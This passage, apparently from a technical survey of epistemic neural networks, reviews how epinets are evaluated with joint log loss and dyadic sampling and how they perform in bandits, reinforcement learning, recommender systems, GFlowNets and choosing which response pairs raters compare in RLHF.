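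Osband and colleagues recognized that someone could design such a "cheating" agent, so they used augmented dyadic sampling, which randomly crops and flips each copy so that no two images in the batch are identical. All the joint losses rose, but the ranking did not change and the epinet kept its large lead over ResNets and ensembles. The epinet could not have learned the simple rule, because its training did not involve repeated images in a batch. The result also suggests that its good score does not depend on the copies being identical.

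Cropping does not solve a related problem with the labels. Each photograph in these datasets has one recorded label, which the test assigns to every copy, so copies of an ambiguous photograph can never receive different labels. Treating all doubt as epistemic therefore always scores at least as well as multiplying the same marginals, however ambiguous the photographs are.

The result would change if a new person labelled each of the ten copies. Suppose that, for each of the two photographs, 70 per cent of people give one label and 30 per cent give another, and that the network predicts these shares exactly. Multiplying the marginals is then correct and has an expected loss of 6.11 nats. The wholly epistemic model gives zero probability to any batch in which people disagree about the same photograph, so its loss is infinite 97 per cent of the time.

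The Testbed draws a fresh label for every copy of an input, so models that fail to distinguish ambiguity from lack of data get worse dyadic scores. The image tests cannot draw fresh labels, but this should rarely cause errors if identical images nearly always get the same label, as Osband and colleagues believe. A dataset with many labels per photograph, such as the one Johnson and colleagues used for pair predictors, would allow a direct check.

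Copied labels may also explain two of the ImageNet results. The first is the benefit of dividing the epinet's scores by a number below 1 after training. This turns some aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, which generally improves results on a test with copied labels. The second is that the heteroscedastic model came close to the ensemble of 100, although it is meant to represent label noise. Osband and colleagues point out that this model can be written as a kind of epinet. If every image in a batch shares one sample of the noise, the noise works like an epistemic index and represents uncertainty that a single label would remove.

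### Photographs unlike the training data

In *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022) tested the same trained networks, without retraining them, on three image collections that differ from ImageNet's usual photographs. Their ensembles had up to 30 members.

ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. The epinet had about the same accuracy as the ResNet it was attached to, below 10 per cent. It reduced calibration error and slightly reduced marginal log loss, though a larger ResNet achieved a similar reduction in marginal loss. Its joint log loss was much lower than that of both the single ResNets and the ensembles.

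A network can have this advantage and still misclassify both of the photographs in a test. If it gives the right label a probability of 0.05 for each photograph, and each appears five times, its joint loss is 30 nats when it multiplies its marginals but only 6 nats if its uncertainty is wholly epistemic. The lower loss mainly means that one correct label would stop the network from repeating its mistake on the same photograph. This is useful for a system that learns from feedback, but it doesn't help a system that has to classify each photograph correctly the first time.

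Lu and colleagues describe the models' confidence on ImageNet-A as reasonable. The average probability of the predicted label was between 34 and 42 per cent across models, and each model made wrong predictions with more than 95 per cent confidence on fewer than 5 per cent of the photographs. The epinet's average confidence, though, was at least 24 percentage points above its accuracy.

ImageNet-O contains photographs of things that belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The test measures how well a model separates these photographs from ordinary ones by giving them a lower top probability. The epinet did better than the ResNets, which did better than the ensembles, but even the epinet was not much better than guessing. The ResNets and ensembles gave higher top probabilities to the ImageNet-O photographs than to the ordinary ones.

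This test relies on the top probability, so it does not use the epinet's ability to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. How much predictions vary with the epistemic index might be a better warning sign, but Lu and colleagues did not report that score.

ImageNet-C consists of ordinary test images damaged by 16 types of corruption at five levels of severity. On these images, the epinet had about the same classification error and marginal loss as its ResNet, slightly better calibration, and again a far lower joint loss. All the models became less confident as the damage increased, although none had been trained on such corruptions.

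Post-training temperatures tuned on ordinary ImageNet photographs made every model worse on ImageNet-A, and made the ResNets and epinets worse on ImageNet-C. Lu and colleagues conclude that an epinet is far from a complete solution to unfamiliar inputs, and that the networks need stronger priors that account for such inputs.

### Separating dependence from marginal accuracy

In *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty* (2020), a year before the first version of *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Wang, Sun and Grosse argued against using joint likelihood to test predicted dependence, because a method can lower its joint loss just by making better marginal predictions. In their regression experiments, marginal scores almost completely determined the joint scores. They also objected that the points in a random batch are nearly uncorrelated.

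Errors in the marginal predictions can matter more than errors in the correlation. Suppose two outputs are jointly normal with a true correlation of 0.1. Ignoring the correlation adds 0.005 nats to the average log loss, while overstating both standard deviations by 20 per cent adds 0.059 nats, almost twelve times as much. If the true correlation is 0.5, ignoring it adds 0.144 nats, so which error matters more depends largely on the inputs chosen.

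In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband and colleagues reply that joint loss does provide new information. Methods with almost equal marginal losses on the Testbed differed by about 0.4 nats in joint loss at order 10, which supports their claim. Dyadic sampling repeats inputs to address the objection about uncorrelated batches. But a dyadic score still includes marginal accuracy, so it is hard to interpret when marginal losses differ. On ImageNet, for instance, MIMO's better marginal predictions would by themselves have lowered its joint loss.

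Wang and colleagues proposed a different solution, cross-normalized log-likelihood. They keep a model's predicted correlations but replace its predicted means and variances with those of a reference model. They also use the reference model to find strongly correlated inputs and group them into batches of five. Each model serves as the reference in turn, so the result does not depend on one choice. This score tests correlations between predictions for different inputs, which dyadic sampling mostly misses. It is designed for regression with normally distributed predictions, and classification would need a different way to separate correlations from marginals.

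On synthetic data with known correlations, the score agreed well with the accuracy of the models' predicted correlations. A practical test had each model choose training examples expected to improve its predictions at known test points. Models that predicted correlations more accurately tended to get better results (correlation 0.76).

On eight public regression datasets, they ranked seven methods from 0 (best) to 6 (worst):

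| Method | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method | 1.82 |
| Deep ensemble | 1.91 |
| Gaussian process | 2.02 |
| Functional Bayesian network, with a prior on outputs instead of weights | 2.28 |
| Noisy natural gradient, which learns related weight uncertainties | 3.88 |
| Bayes by backprop | 4.36 |
| Dropout | 4.73 |

Dropout had good marginal likelihoods but the worst predicted correlations overall. This result, from a separate group using a different score, agrees with the Testbed's main finding that methods with good marginal scores can still make poor joint predictions.

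Plain ensembles came second here but did no better than a single network on the Testbed. The amount of training data may partly explain the difference. Wang and colleagues trained on a fifth of each public dataset, whereas some Testbed problems have only one to ten examples, and prior functions matter most when data is that scarce. The tasks and scores also differ, so neither result shows how well ensembles predict dependence in general.

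### Testing what a model learns

On ordinary random batches, joint loss is a learner's total loss on typical data. This interpretation doesn't hold under dyadic sampling, because few real systems receive a stream of data in which only two inputs repeat many times.

Kirsch and colleagues, who see a use for both marginal and joint loss, suggest combining them. A model first takes in $n$ new labels by conditioning its joint prediction on them, without retraining. The test then measures its marginal loss on fresh inputs from ordinary data:

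$$-\ln \hat P(y \mid x,\; x_1,y_1,\dots,x_n,y_n)$$

This score depends only on how well the model predicts after learning, whereas joint loss adds up the loss at every step. In the earlier example of five heads from one coin in the bag, the total loss was 1.79 nats for the exact predictor and 3.47 for the predictor that never learns. On the fifth toss alone, after four heads, their losses are 0.18 and 0.69 nats. The fifth toss shows more clearly how much the exact predictor has learned, because the totals include the first toss, where both predictors have the same loss.

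Kirsch and colleagues propose two practical versions of the test. In active learning, the model chooses which inputs people should label. In active sampling, the labels already exist, and the model picks the most useful examples for training. Both tests use related inputs that a real system might encounter, so a model cannot succeed just by recognizing repeated images. They are also more demanding, because the approximate joint prediction must stay accurate as labels accumulate. Early experiments on handwritten digits raised doubts about whether current methods can maintain that accuracy.

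### Tests built by the method's designers

Members of the same DeepMind team developed the epinet, the Neural Testbed and dyadic sampling, and ran the test of distribution shift. Members of this team also developed two of the three methods that clearly beat a plain network on the original Testbed, the hypermodel and the ensemble with prior functions (the third was SGMCMC). The team's design choices could therefore favour its own methods even if it tuned every competitor carefully. For example, the ensemble's prior functions used the same distribution as the Testbed's data generator.

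Several features of the work reduce this concern. The code is public, and anyone can generate new Testbed problems, so a method cannot succeed by fitting a fixed set of test examples. The group also tuned other groups' methods on the joint score and reported where the epinet did not help, including in its own study of unfamiliar photographs.

Other groups have since tested epinets in different ways, with mixed results. Experiments in the paper on molecular designs fit the Testbed's finding that models with similar marginal losses can have very different joint losses. Johnson and colleagues tested an epinet that greatly underestimated its own error, although they had tuned it only on single labels.

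## Results in bandits and reinforcement learning

The guarantees for decisions require joint predictions far more accurate than any large network is known to make, so experiments are needed to show whether better joint predictions improve decisions in practice. The most direct evidence comes from DeepMind's team, which tested the same methods on the Testbed and on decision problems, then checked whether the methods that predicted well also made good decisions.

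### The neural bandit

In the second half of *The Neural Testbed*, Osband and colleagues turn the benchmark's random networks into bandit problems. Each action is a list of $d$ random numbers, which a hidden random network converts into the probability that the learner receives a reward of 1 rather than 0. There are $20d$ actions, so a problem with 50 dimensions has 1,000. Over 50,000 rounds, a learner could try each of these 1,000 actions 50 times, but it loses much less reward if it generalizes from one action to similar ones.

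Osband and colleagues tested all seven Testbed methods except SGMCMC. Every learner used Thompson sampling, so the methods differed only in the functions they supplied. The researchers kept the Testbed settings, except that the penalty on large weights shrank as data accumulated. They ran everything ten times and compared each method's total regret with its Testbed losses. Methods with a lower joint loss at order 10 had clearly lower regret, while marginal loss had no significant relation to regret. Both results held in 2, 10 and 50 dimensions.

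*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (UAI 2023) repeats the experiment with 1,000 actions in 100 dimensions, dropping Bayes by backprop and adding the epinet. Bandit performance had a correlation of −0.01 with marginal quality on the Testbed (interval −0.23 to 0.21) and 0.73 with joint quality (interval 0.65 to 0.81). Joint quality therefore accounts for about half of the variation in performance (0.73² ≈ 0.53).

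The epinet had the lowest regret at every stage of the run, and it beat large ensembles while using orders of magnitude less computation, according to the paper. The paper plots regret against computation without listing the values, but parameter counts show where the saving comes from. With the Testbed architecture and 100 inputs, one network has 7,702 weights and biases, and the learnable part of the epinet adds 2,881, for a total of 10,583. An ensemble of 100 networks has 770,200, about 73 times as many. All these models are small, and the team estimates that reproducing all the paper's experiments would cost less than 10 dollars in cloud computing.

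### Six methods in two groups

The lack of correlation between marginal loss and regret in the first bandit experiment is weaker evidence against the importance of marginal accuracy than it seems. After tuning, the six methods' average marginal losses were all between 0.128 and 0.130 nats, which left almost no variation to correlate with regret. Marginal accuracy still matters, since a network that gave every action a probability of 0.5 would have to choose at random. The experiment does show that methods with nearly equal marginal losses can make decisions of very different quality.

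The joint losses vary more, but they fall into two groups. The four methods without prior functions did about as badly as the plain network, while the two with prior functions, the hypermodel and one of the ensembles, did much better. Across these averages, joint loss has a correlation of 0.98 with the presence of a prior function. Any other benefit of prior functions would therefore look like a benefit of joint accuracy. The epinet in the 2023 experiment also belongs to the group with prior functions. Running more random seeds narrows the confidence interval around 0.73 but does not increase the number of methods beyond six.

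The prior functions also suit this bandit unusually well, because the ensemble and the epinet draw them from the same distribution of networks that generates the rewards. A correct prior should lower both joint loss and regret, so the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Osband and colleagues caution that the way Thompson sampling picks actions may introduce confounding factors.

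Comparing the ensembles with and without prior functions avoids some of these problems, since the two are otherwise nearly identical. The ensemble with prior functions made better joint predictions and better decisions. This is good evidence that prior functions help exploration, at least when they match the problem, but it supports the claim about joint accuracy only indirectly.

### Keeping one index for a whole episode

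In reinforcement learning, an action also affects the agent's next state, so a reward may come many steps later. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the total future reward of each action in each state. The 2023 paper's ENN-DQN agent replaces this network with an ENN. The agent uses the same index $z$ throughout an episode and always takes the action with the highest estimated value under that index.

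Suppose the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, received reward $r$ and arrived in state $s'$. The training loss for this step is

$$\Bigl(f_\theta(s,z)_a - r - \gamma \max_{a'} f_{\theta'}(s',z)_{a'}\Bigr)^2$$

where $\theta'$ is an older copy of the parameters, which keeps training stable, and $\gamma = 0.99$ makes later rewards count slightly less. The same $z$ appears on both sides. If one of the functions predicts a large reward in $s'$, that function therefore learns to value the action that leads there, then the action before it, and so on back to the start. Each $z$ ends up with its own plan.

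The DeepSea test environment shows why exploration matters. The agent starts in the top left corner of a grid with $N$ rows and $N$ columns and moves down one row per step, going either left or right. Each move right gives a reward of $-0.01/N$, each move left gives 0, and reaching the bottom right corner gives 1. Only an agent that moves right every time reaches that corner. An agent that learns from what it has seen so far finds that moving right lowers its reward and stops doing it. With 20 rows, an agent that moves at random reaches the corner about once in a million episodes.

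Suppose half of the functions assign the unseen corner a high enough value that the agent moves right in every row, and the other half lead it to move left. An agent that keeps the same index for a whole episode reaches the corner in half of its episodes. If it drew a new index in every row, it would move right with probability 0.5 each time, the same as moving at random.

### The behaviour suite

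DeepSea belongs to bsuite, a collection of small environments for testing separate skills such as exploration, memory and coping with noise. Its rewards do not come from random neural networks, so the prior functions no longer match the way the rewards are generated. In the 2023 experiments, each agent acted at random for 100 steps, and the outputs of the prior functions were then rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1.

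| Method | Exploration tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | Extremely poor | Good on basic tasks, fairly good on most others, extremely poor on memory |
| Plain ensemble, dropout | About the same as DQN | About the same as DQN |
| Hypermodel | Better, but not on the hardest tasks | No marked difference |
| Ensemble with prior functions | Far better, solves large DeepSea grids | About the same as the plain ensemble |
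| Epinet | Solves large DeepSea grids | Similar, but less robust to changes of scale |

Overall, the epinet scored about as well as large ensembles with prior functions, again with much less computation. Agents with good joint predictions on the Testbed also did well on bsuite, and the quality of their marginal predictions had no strong relation to their scores. This strengthens the case that joint predictions matter for decisions, because the relationship also holds outside the kind of problem on which the team tuned the methods.

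However, the gains are concentrated in exploration. On tasks where an agent soon finds the reward by itself, a plain DQN did about as well as any other agent. The epinet's weakness on changes of scale fits the team's earlier experience that it is sensitive to the scale of its prior. No agent had a memory mechanism, so better uncertainty estimates could not have helped on memory tasks.

### HyperAgent

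Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), a group outside DeepMind, have since built a simpler agent on the same idea. *Q-Star Meets Scalable Posterior Sampling* describes this agent, HyperAgent, which makes only the last layer of a DQN depend on the index. For each action, the last layer's weights are $A\xi + b$, where $\xi$ is an index of four numbers and $A$ and $b$ are learned. HyperAgent also has a fixed prior function, and it adds noise to the rewards as hypermodel training does.

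HyperAgent solved DeepSea grids of up to 120 by 120, and the number of episodes it needed grew in proportion to grid size. The rival methods, including ENN-DQN, did not solve the larger grids within the limit of 10,000 episodes. Li and colleagues attribute this to the epinet taking the raw state as an input. A DeepSea state has one entry per cell, which makes 400 inputs at size 20 and 14,400 at size 120. Even at size 20, HyperAgent had 5 per cent as many parameters as ENN-DQN. Li and colleagues wrote their own version of ENN-DQN for this test, so some of the gap could come from the implementation.

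Another HyperAgent experiment compared keeping one index for the whole episode with drawing a new one in each state, and the two performed almost identically. This is surprising given the earlier argument about plans. One possible explanation is that HyperAgent's default training draws a fresh index for the next state every time, so the network learns the average, over many draws, of the best sampled value there. If two untried actions have independent, normally distributed values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the larger of the two averages 0.56. The value function for every index then makes the unexplored state look worth visiting, so the agent heads for it whichever index it draws. In that case, uncertainty guides the plan through the learned values, and a fixed index adds little.

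On 26 Atari video games, Li and colleagues gave each agent 2 million steps of experience. The score below is an average over the middle half of the results, on a scale where 1 is human level:

| Agent | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Published version of DQN (double DQN) | 0.13 | 0.11–0.15 |
| The same method with HyperAgent's settings | 0.70 | 0.69–0.71 |
| HyperAgent | 1.22 | 1.15–1.30 |

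The agent in the middle row matches HyperAgent in everything except the last layer and the changes that go with it, which makes this one of the better comparisons in the literature. HyperAgent gains 0.52 over that agent. Better settings alone had already produced a gain of 0.57, so any comparison between agents with different settings calls for caution. Li and colleagues did not measure joint loss, so the result does not show whether HyperAgent does better because its joint predictions are more accurate.

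Agents can also reach human level on these games without sophisticated exploration. An agent called BBF does so with $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration, which usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally takes a random one. BBF needs about 20 times as many parameters as HyperAgent and several extra training techniques.

### Recommender systems

Recommendation is a natural use for an epinet because a service gets feedback only on the items it shows. *Scalable Neural Contextual Bandit for Recommender Systems* (Zhu and Van Roy, 2023) introduces an epinet-based recommender and tests it on two large real-world recommendation datasets. Compared with other neural bandit methods, the recommender raised the click rate by at least 9 per cent in one experiment and user ratings by at least 6 per cent in the other. It matched the best competitor's performance with at least 29 per cent fewer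 user interactions.

Two of the competitors, NeuralUCB and neural Thompson sampling, need a matrix with a row and a column for every weight in the network, which means a trillion entries for a million weights. Zhu and Van Roy expect that full-scale versions of both would perform about as well as the epinet but use orders of magnitude more computation. If so, the epinet's advantage here is that it needs less computation. Both methods also estimate the epistemic uncertainty of each item separately, without using relations between items. If they would match the epinet, a recommender may need only these separate estimates, and not joint predictions of which items' values rise and fall together.

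The new recommender also represents users and items differently from its competitors. It multiplies the user and item descriptions entry by entry and feeds the result to the epinet along with both originals. Adding uncertainty to an older recommender design gave worse results, so some of the improvement comes from the representation.

*Epinet for Content Cold Start* describes Meta's five-day experiment with an epinet on Facebook Reels, a short-video service, with about 12 million users in each group. The epinet helped propose new videos (those with fewer than 10,000 views), and a separate ranking system decided which proposals users saw. For each request, the system drew one index of five numbers and used it to score every candidate video.

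Views of new videos rose by 17 per cent overall. Likes per view rose most for the videos with the fewest views, and users watched more of the recommended videos to the end. Watch score, which records whether someone watched for long enough, improved least, even though it was the only signal the epinet was trained to predict.

The control group's system always proposed the videos that looked best, and it also lacked the additional network to which Meta attached the epinet. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of exploring from the effect of a larger model. A third group that used the full network with $z$ set to zero could have separated them, because the epinet multiplies its outputs by $z$ and would have contributed nothing.

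Both groups' models also retrained every hour on data pooled from all the systems that propose videos. Data from the epinet's exploration made up a tiny share of that pool, and the control model could learn from it too. Meta's team argues that the two groups' users looked different enough to the models that this had little effect. But exploration is meant to help through what the system learns, and this set-up leaves it unclear how much of the gain came about that way. Nobody has compared the epinet with a less computationally demanding form of exploration on the same service. Such a comparison can be close, as in the news experiment by Cai and colleagues.

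### Building varied objects

A GFlowNet explores to find every kind of high-reward object, but it often keeps generating the first kind it discovers. Muhammad and Lahlou have the GFlowNet draw an epistemic index when it starts building each object and keep that index until the object is complete.

One of their tasks is to write strings of balanced parentheses. From 16,000 attempts, they counted the different valid strings that a small transformer produced with and without an epinet:

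| String length | With epinet | Without epinet | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 260 | 207 | 26% |
| 24 | 216 | 189 | 14% |
| 32 | 135 | 120 | 13% |

There are 1,430 valid strings of length 16, and the epinet raised the share found from 14 to 18 per cent. The gain shrinks as the strings get longer and the search gets harder. The counts have no error ranges, and the only comparison in this task was with a model that had no special exploration.

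On an 8 by 8 grid with very sparse rewards, both epinet versions found all four high-reward corners within 100,000 attempts, while the ordinary GFlowNet mostly stayed near its starting point. On a 16 by 16 grid with a budget of 32,000 attempts, only the modified epinet, which picks random prior networks as it goes, did well. The standard epinet did about as badly as the ordinary GFlowNet. Muhammad and Lahlou note that the ordinary GFlowNet also learns the small grids if it gets more attempts, so an epinet may not be worth adding when extra attempts are easy to run.

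### What a controlled test would vary

All these experiments compare whole methods, which differ in architecture, priors and training as well as in joint accuracy. A cleaner test would use one trained ENN and vary only how the learner draws $z$. One learner would use the same $z$ for all actions, and another would draw a new $z$ for each action. Their marginal predictions would be identical at first, so any early difference in regret would have to come from how the predictions for different actions are related. Redrawing $z$ over time is a separate question, and the HyperAgent result suggests that doing so can have little effect.

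Another useful test would vary the scale of the prior function in one architecture, from far too small to far too large, and measure regret and joint loss on the actions the learner is considering. If regret depends on the accuracy of joint predictions, it should be lowest near the scale that gives the lowest joint loss. If regret instead kept falling as the scale grew and joint loss worsened, that would mean learners benefit from extra variation whether or not it is accurate, as the proofs for linear bandits with deliberately enlarged noise suggest they can.

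The drug-molecule search described earlier comes closest to this second test, because it varied the prior and kept most of the epinet the same. The choice of prior changed the average strength of the ten best molecules by at most 0.016 of the maximum, although it had made a large difference to joint loss in the same paper's tests on simulated functions.

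## Uncertain reward models and the choice of what to ask raters

Companies that train chatbots face a problem much like a bandit learner's. They choose which answers paid raters compare, and the results change how the chatbot answers later. An ENN can help by estimating which comparisons would be most informative.

### Learning rewards from choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adapts a language model to people's preferences. As Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, the usual process has three steps:

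1. The language model writes two responses to a prompt, and a human rater picks the better one.
2. Developers fit a reward model, a network that scores responses, to many such choices.
3. They adjust the language model so that its responses get higher scores.

Developers usually build the reward model from a language model. They remove its output layer and add a head, a small network that turns the last-layer features (the embedding) into a single number. Raters only pick a winner, so training needs a formula that links scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

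$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}} = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\bigr)$$

where $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1.1 gives 0.75 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training minimizes the log loss of the observed choices. A reward model is therefore a classifier whose input is a pair of responses and whose label is the winner, so marginal and joint log loss apply to it as they do to any other classifier.

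### Uncertainty about a difference

Since a choice depends only on the difference between two rewards, a label is informative only if that difference is uncertain. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(r - r') = \mathrm{Var}(r) + \mathrm{Var}(r') - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(r, r')$$

Suppose each reward has variance 1 and the two have the same mean. The table shows how the correlation between them affects the choice probability when the difference is one standard deviation below or above zero:

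| Correlation | Variance of the difference | Choice probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.20 to 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.27 to 0.73 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.46 to 0.54 |

Two paraphrases are an example of the bottom row. A reward model may be very uncertain whether raters will like their content, but the answer is the same for both, so comparing them would provide almost no information. A model that stores a separate variance for each response cannot distinguish this case from the top row, so it would waste labels on paraphrases. An ENN gets the difference in reward right if it scores both responses with the same epistemic index and has learned to score them alike.

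Raters' choices between responses also can't reveal a constant added to the rewards of all responses to a prompt. If one reward function gives two responses 0 and 1, and another gives them 5 and 6, both predict that the second response wins 73 per cent of the time. If the two functions are equally likely, each response's reward has a variance of 6.25, and no number of comparisons will reduce it. A rule that asks raters about the responses with the most uncertain rewards could therefore keep selecting responses indefinitely because of this variance.

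### Three rules for picking a pair

The simplest rule based on uncertainty, which Dwaracherla and colleagues call infomax, picks the pair of candidate responses whose choice probability varies most with the epistemic index. If two equally likely reward functions give the first response a 0.1 and a 0.9 chance of winning, the variance is 0.16, and if both give 0.5, it is zero. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so a reward model with a single set of scores cannot distinguish a pair that needs a label from one on which raters are evenly split.

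As with the coin of unknown bias, this variance is a property of joint predictions, in this case predictions of the choices two raters would make on the same pair.

A second rule uses the mutual information between the label and the reward function. This is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, as in the epistemic score that Ahdritz and colleagues analyse. If two reward functions give probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the mutual information is 0.69 − 0.33 = 0.37 nats, and if both give 0.5, it is zero. When the functions differ only slightly, it is roughly the variance divided by $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the average probability. The two rules can therefore rank pairs differently. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 have a variance of 0.010 and a mutual information of 0.020 nats. Probabilities of 0.01 and 0.19 have a lower variance,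 0.008, but a higher mutual information, 0.054 nats.

A third rule, double Thompson sampling, favors good responses instead of uncertain comparisons. It draws one index and takes the response with the highest reward under it, then draws more indices until one ranks a different response first. The rater compares the two responses.

A constructed example shows how the rules can differ. Responses A and B have rewards of 3.25 and 2.75, with either order equally likely under the model. Responses C and D have rewards of 1 and −1, again with either order equally likely. The choice probability has a variance of 0.145 for C against D, 0.015 for A against B, and 0.003 for any other pair. Infomax therefore selects C and D, although neither can be the best response. Double Thompson sampling always selects A and B. Infomax's selection would still be right if the rater's answer about C and D improved the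 network's predictions on other prompts.

Double Thompson sampling has a different weakness. If the two best candidates are paraphrases whose rewards differ by 0.01, and the sampled reward functions rank them differently, it will select that pair for a rater to compare. The rater's probability of choosing either one is then between 0.497 and 0.503, so the label is almost pure noise.

### The first experiment with language models

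Dwaracherla and colleagues tested these ideas at Google DeepMind with Gemini Nano, a small language model. For each prompt, Nano generated 100 candidate responses, and an exploration rule chose two of them. A simulated rater then picked the better one. This rater was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on real human choices.

The learner's ENN was an ensemble of ten heads on top of Nano, whose weights stayed frozen. Each head had two hidden layers of 128 units, and a penalty kept its weights near their random starting values so that the heads would not become alike. Performance was the average probability that the simulated rater would prefer the highest-scoring of 100 new responses over an ordinary response from Nano.

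The researchers compared infomax and double Thompson sampling with two rules that use no uncertainty estimates. Passive exploration, the usual practice, shows the rater two random responses. Boltzmann exploration tends to show the responses with the highest predicted rewards. Double Thompson sampling did best, needing about a tenth as many queries to match the performance that passive exploration reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. The researchers suggest this is because it selects queries for the information they provide, whether or not that information helps to find good responses.

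After 40,000 queries, the ensemble and a single reward model had similar marginal log losses, but the ensemble had a much lower dyadic joint log loss. This reproduces the Testbed's main finding, this time with preference data. Unlike the image tests, this test does not depend on copying one recorded label, because the simulator supplies a choice probability for every query.

The simulated choices were noisy. Two answers to the same query agreed only about 62 per cent of the time on average, as they would if answers split 74 to 26. With this much aleatoric uncertainty, a learner that looked for close votes would often find pairs on which raters simply differ.

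The experiment leaves some doubt about why double Thompson sampling won. That method differs from Boltzmann exploration in both its reward model and its selection rule, and an average of ten heads may be more accurate than one head even when pairs are chosen at random. The comparison with infomax isolates the selection rule better because both agents used the same kind of ensemble, although the researchers tuned each agent's training separately. The pseudocode for infomax omits the exponentials from the Bradley–Terry formula, presumably by mistake, so anyone reusing it would need to restore them.

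All the performance curves levelled off. The language model never changed, so the system could only choose among responses that Nano already produced.

### Paid raters and live users

*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that the right rule for choosing which responses to compare depends on who compares them. When a chatbot asks its own users, both responses should be good, because the users have to read them. Bad responses do no harm if a company is paying raters and the comparison is informative.

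For live users, they recommend double Thompson sampling. For paid raters, they choose the first response by Thompson sampling, then choose the second to maximize the variance of the probability that it is preferred to the first. In the example with four responses, this rule picks A or B first and then the other. It also avoids pairs of paraphrases, for which this variance is close to zero.

The SEA system uses an ensemble of heads on a frozen transformer and updates the language model as labels arrive. In experiments, language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters were trained to summarize Reddit posts, with another reward model as the rater. SEA needed between a fifth and half as many labels as online training with randomly sampled pairs. Some of this gain came from using the ensemble to label extra pairs for training the language model.

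They also compared three selection rules by the quality of the responses shown to raters and by the quality of the trained model:

| Rule | Responses shown during training | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson sampling | Best | Worst |
| Thompson sampling, then highest variance | Middle | Best |
| Most uncertain pair | Worst | Middle |

The right-hand column reverses the order that Dwaracherla and colleagues found for double Thompson sampling and infomax. One likely reason is that SEA also trains the language model on the pairs it selects. Liu and colleagues point out that two responses of similar quality give the language model a weak training signal. This could not have affected the earlier experiment, because its language model was frozen.

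The two uncertainty rules also differ because Liu and colleagues measured the variance of the reward difference rather than of the choice probability. Suppose two reward functions score the first response 4 and 10 points above the second. The reward difference has a variance of 9. But the probabilities that the first response is chosen are 0.98 and 0.99995, so the variance of the choice probability is below 0.0001. A rule based on reward differences could select such pairs for labeling, even though the rater's choice is almost certain under both functions.

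Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, combine the two aims in one formula. Their learner picks the policy that maximizes

$$\text{expected reward} + \frac{\lambda}{2} \times \text{mutual information}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of information. If one option has an expected reward of 1 and teaches nothing, and another has an expected reward of 0.9 and yields 0.37 nats, the learner takes the second when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.54. They prove that regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt T$ over $T$ episodes. The paper is theoretical, and its information term also counts numerical rewards that the learner never sees. A single choice between two responses can carry at most 0.69 nats.

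### Exploration with a nine-billion-parameter model

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, published in March 2026, the DeepMind team (Asghari, Chute and colleagues) trained Gemma 9B, an open language model from 2024, on 200,000 varied prompts from an internal collection. This time both the language model and the reward model kept learning. The rater was again simulated, using a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices.

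The team compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Who writes the responses | How it picks the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | The original model, throughout | At random |
| Periodic RLHF | A model retrained after every 400 batches of 64 labels | At random |
| Online RLHF | The current model, updated after every batch | At random from 16 responses |
| Information-directed exploration | The current model, updated after every batch | Most uncertain of 16 responses |

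The last algorithm adds an ENN to the reward model. The reward model keeps one ordinary head, which trains together with the large network beneath it (the backbone). It also has 100 other heads, each with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. These learn from the same choices, but their training does not change the backbone. Each also has a fixed prior function, a smaller random network with two hidden layers of 256 units. The epistemic index is a whole number from 0 to 100. Index 0 selects the ordinary head. For each higher index, the model selects one of the other heads and its prior function and adds their outputs.

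For each prompt, the language model writes 16 responses, which form 120 pairs. The algorithm computes the choice probability of every pair under each index from 1 to 100 and sends the rater the pair whose probability varies most across the indices, as measured by variance. This is the infomax rule, which underperformed in 2024. It has no term for expected reward, unlike the formula of Qi and colleagues that the name "information-directed" suggests. The pairs include high-reward responses only because the language model that writes them keeps improving.

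Information-directed exploration with fewer than 20,000 labels performed as well as offline RLHF with 200,000. Performance was again the average probability that the simulator prefers the trained model's response to the original model's, here on 1,000 new prompts.

The paper gives two example prompts with the response pairs that the ENN ranked most and least informative. One prompt asks whether a comment about water in food expresses positive or negative sentiment. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." In the second example, the least informative pair was likewise two near-identical sentences, and the most informative was two answers that argued differently. But both examples come from the ENN before it was trained on any labels, when its variance can only reflect how differently random heads respond to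 the two embeddings. A rule that picked the two responses with the most dissimilar embeddings might make similar choices at first without an ENN, but the experiments do not include one.

The design also departs from the theory of prior functions in two ways. First, the prior functions take the embedding as input, so they change as the backbone learns. Second, the 100 heads train on the same labels, with no mention of added noise, although the choices are noisy. In the linear analysis of the epinet, leaving out the added noise made the variance far too small at inputs with plenty of data.

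The second departure may matter little for choosing queries. In the one-dimensional example, leaving out the noise amounted to squaring the correct variance, which does not change how the inputs rank by variance. Infomax depends only on this ranking, so it can work with badly scaled uncertainty estimates that would have a poor joint log loss.

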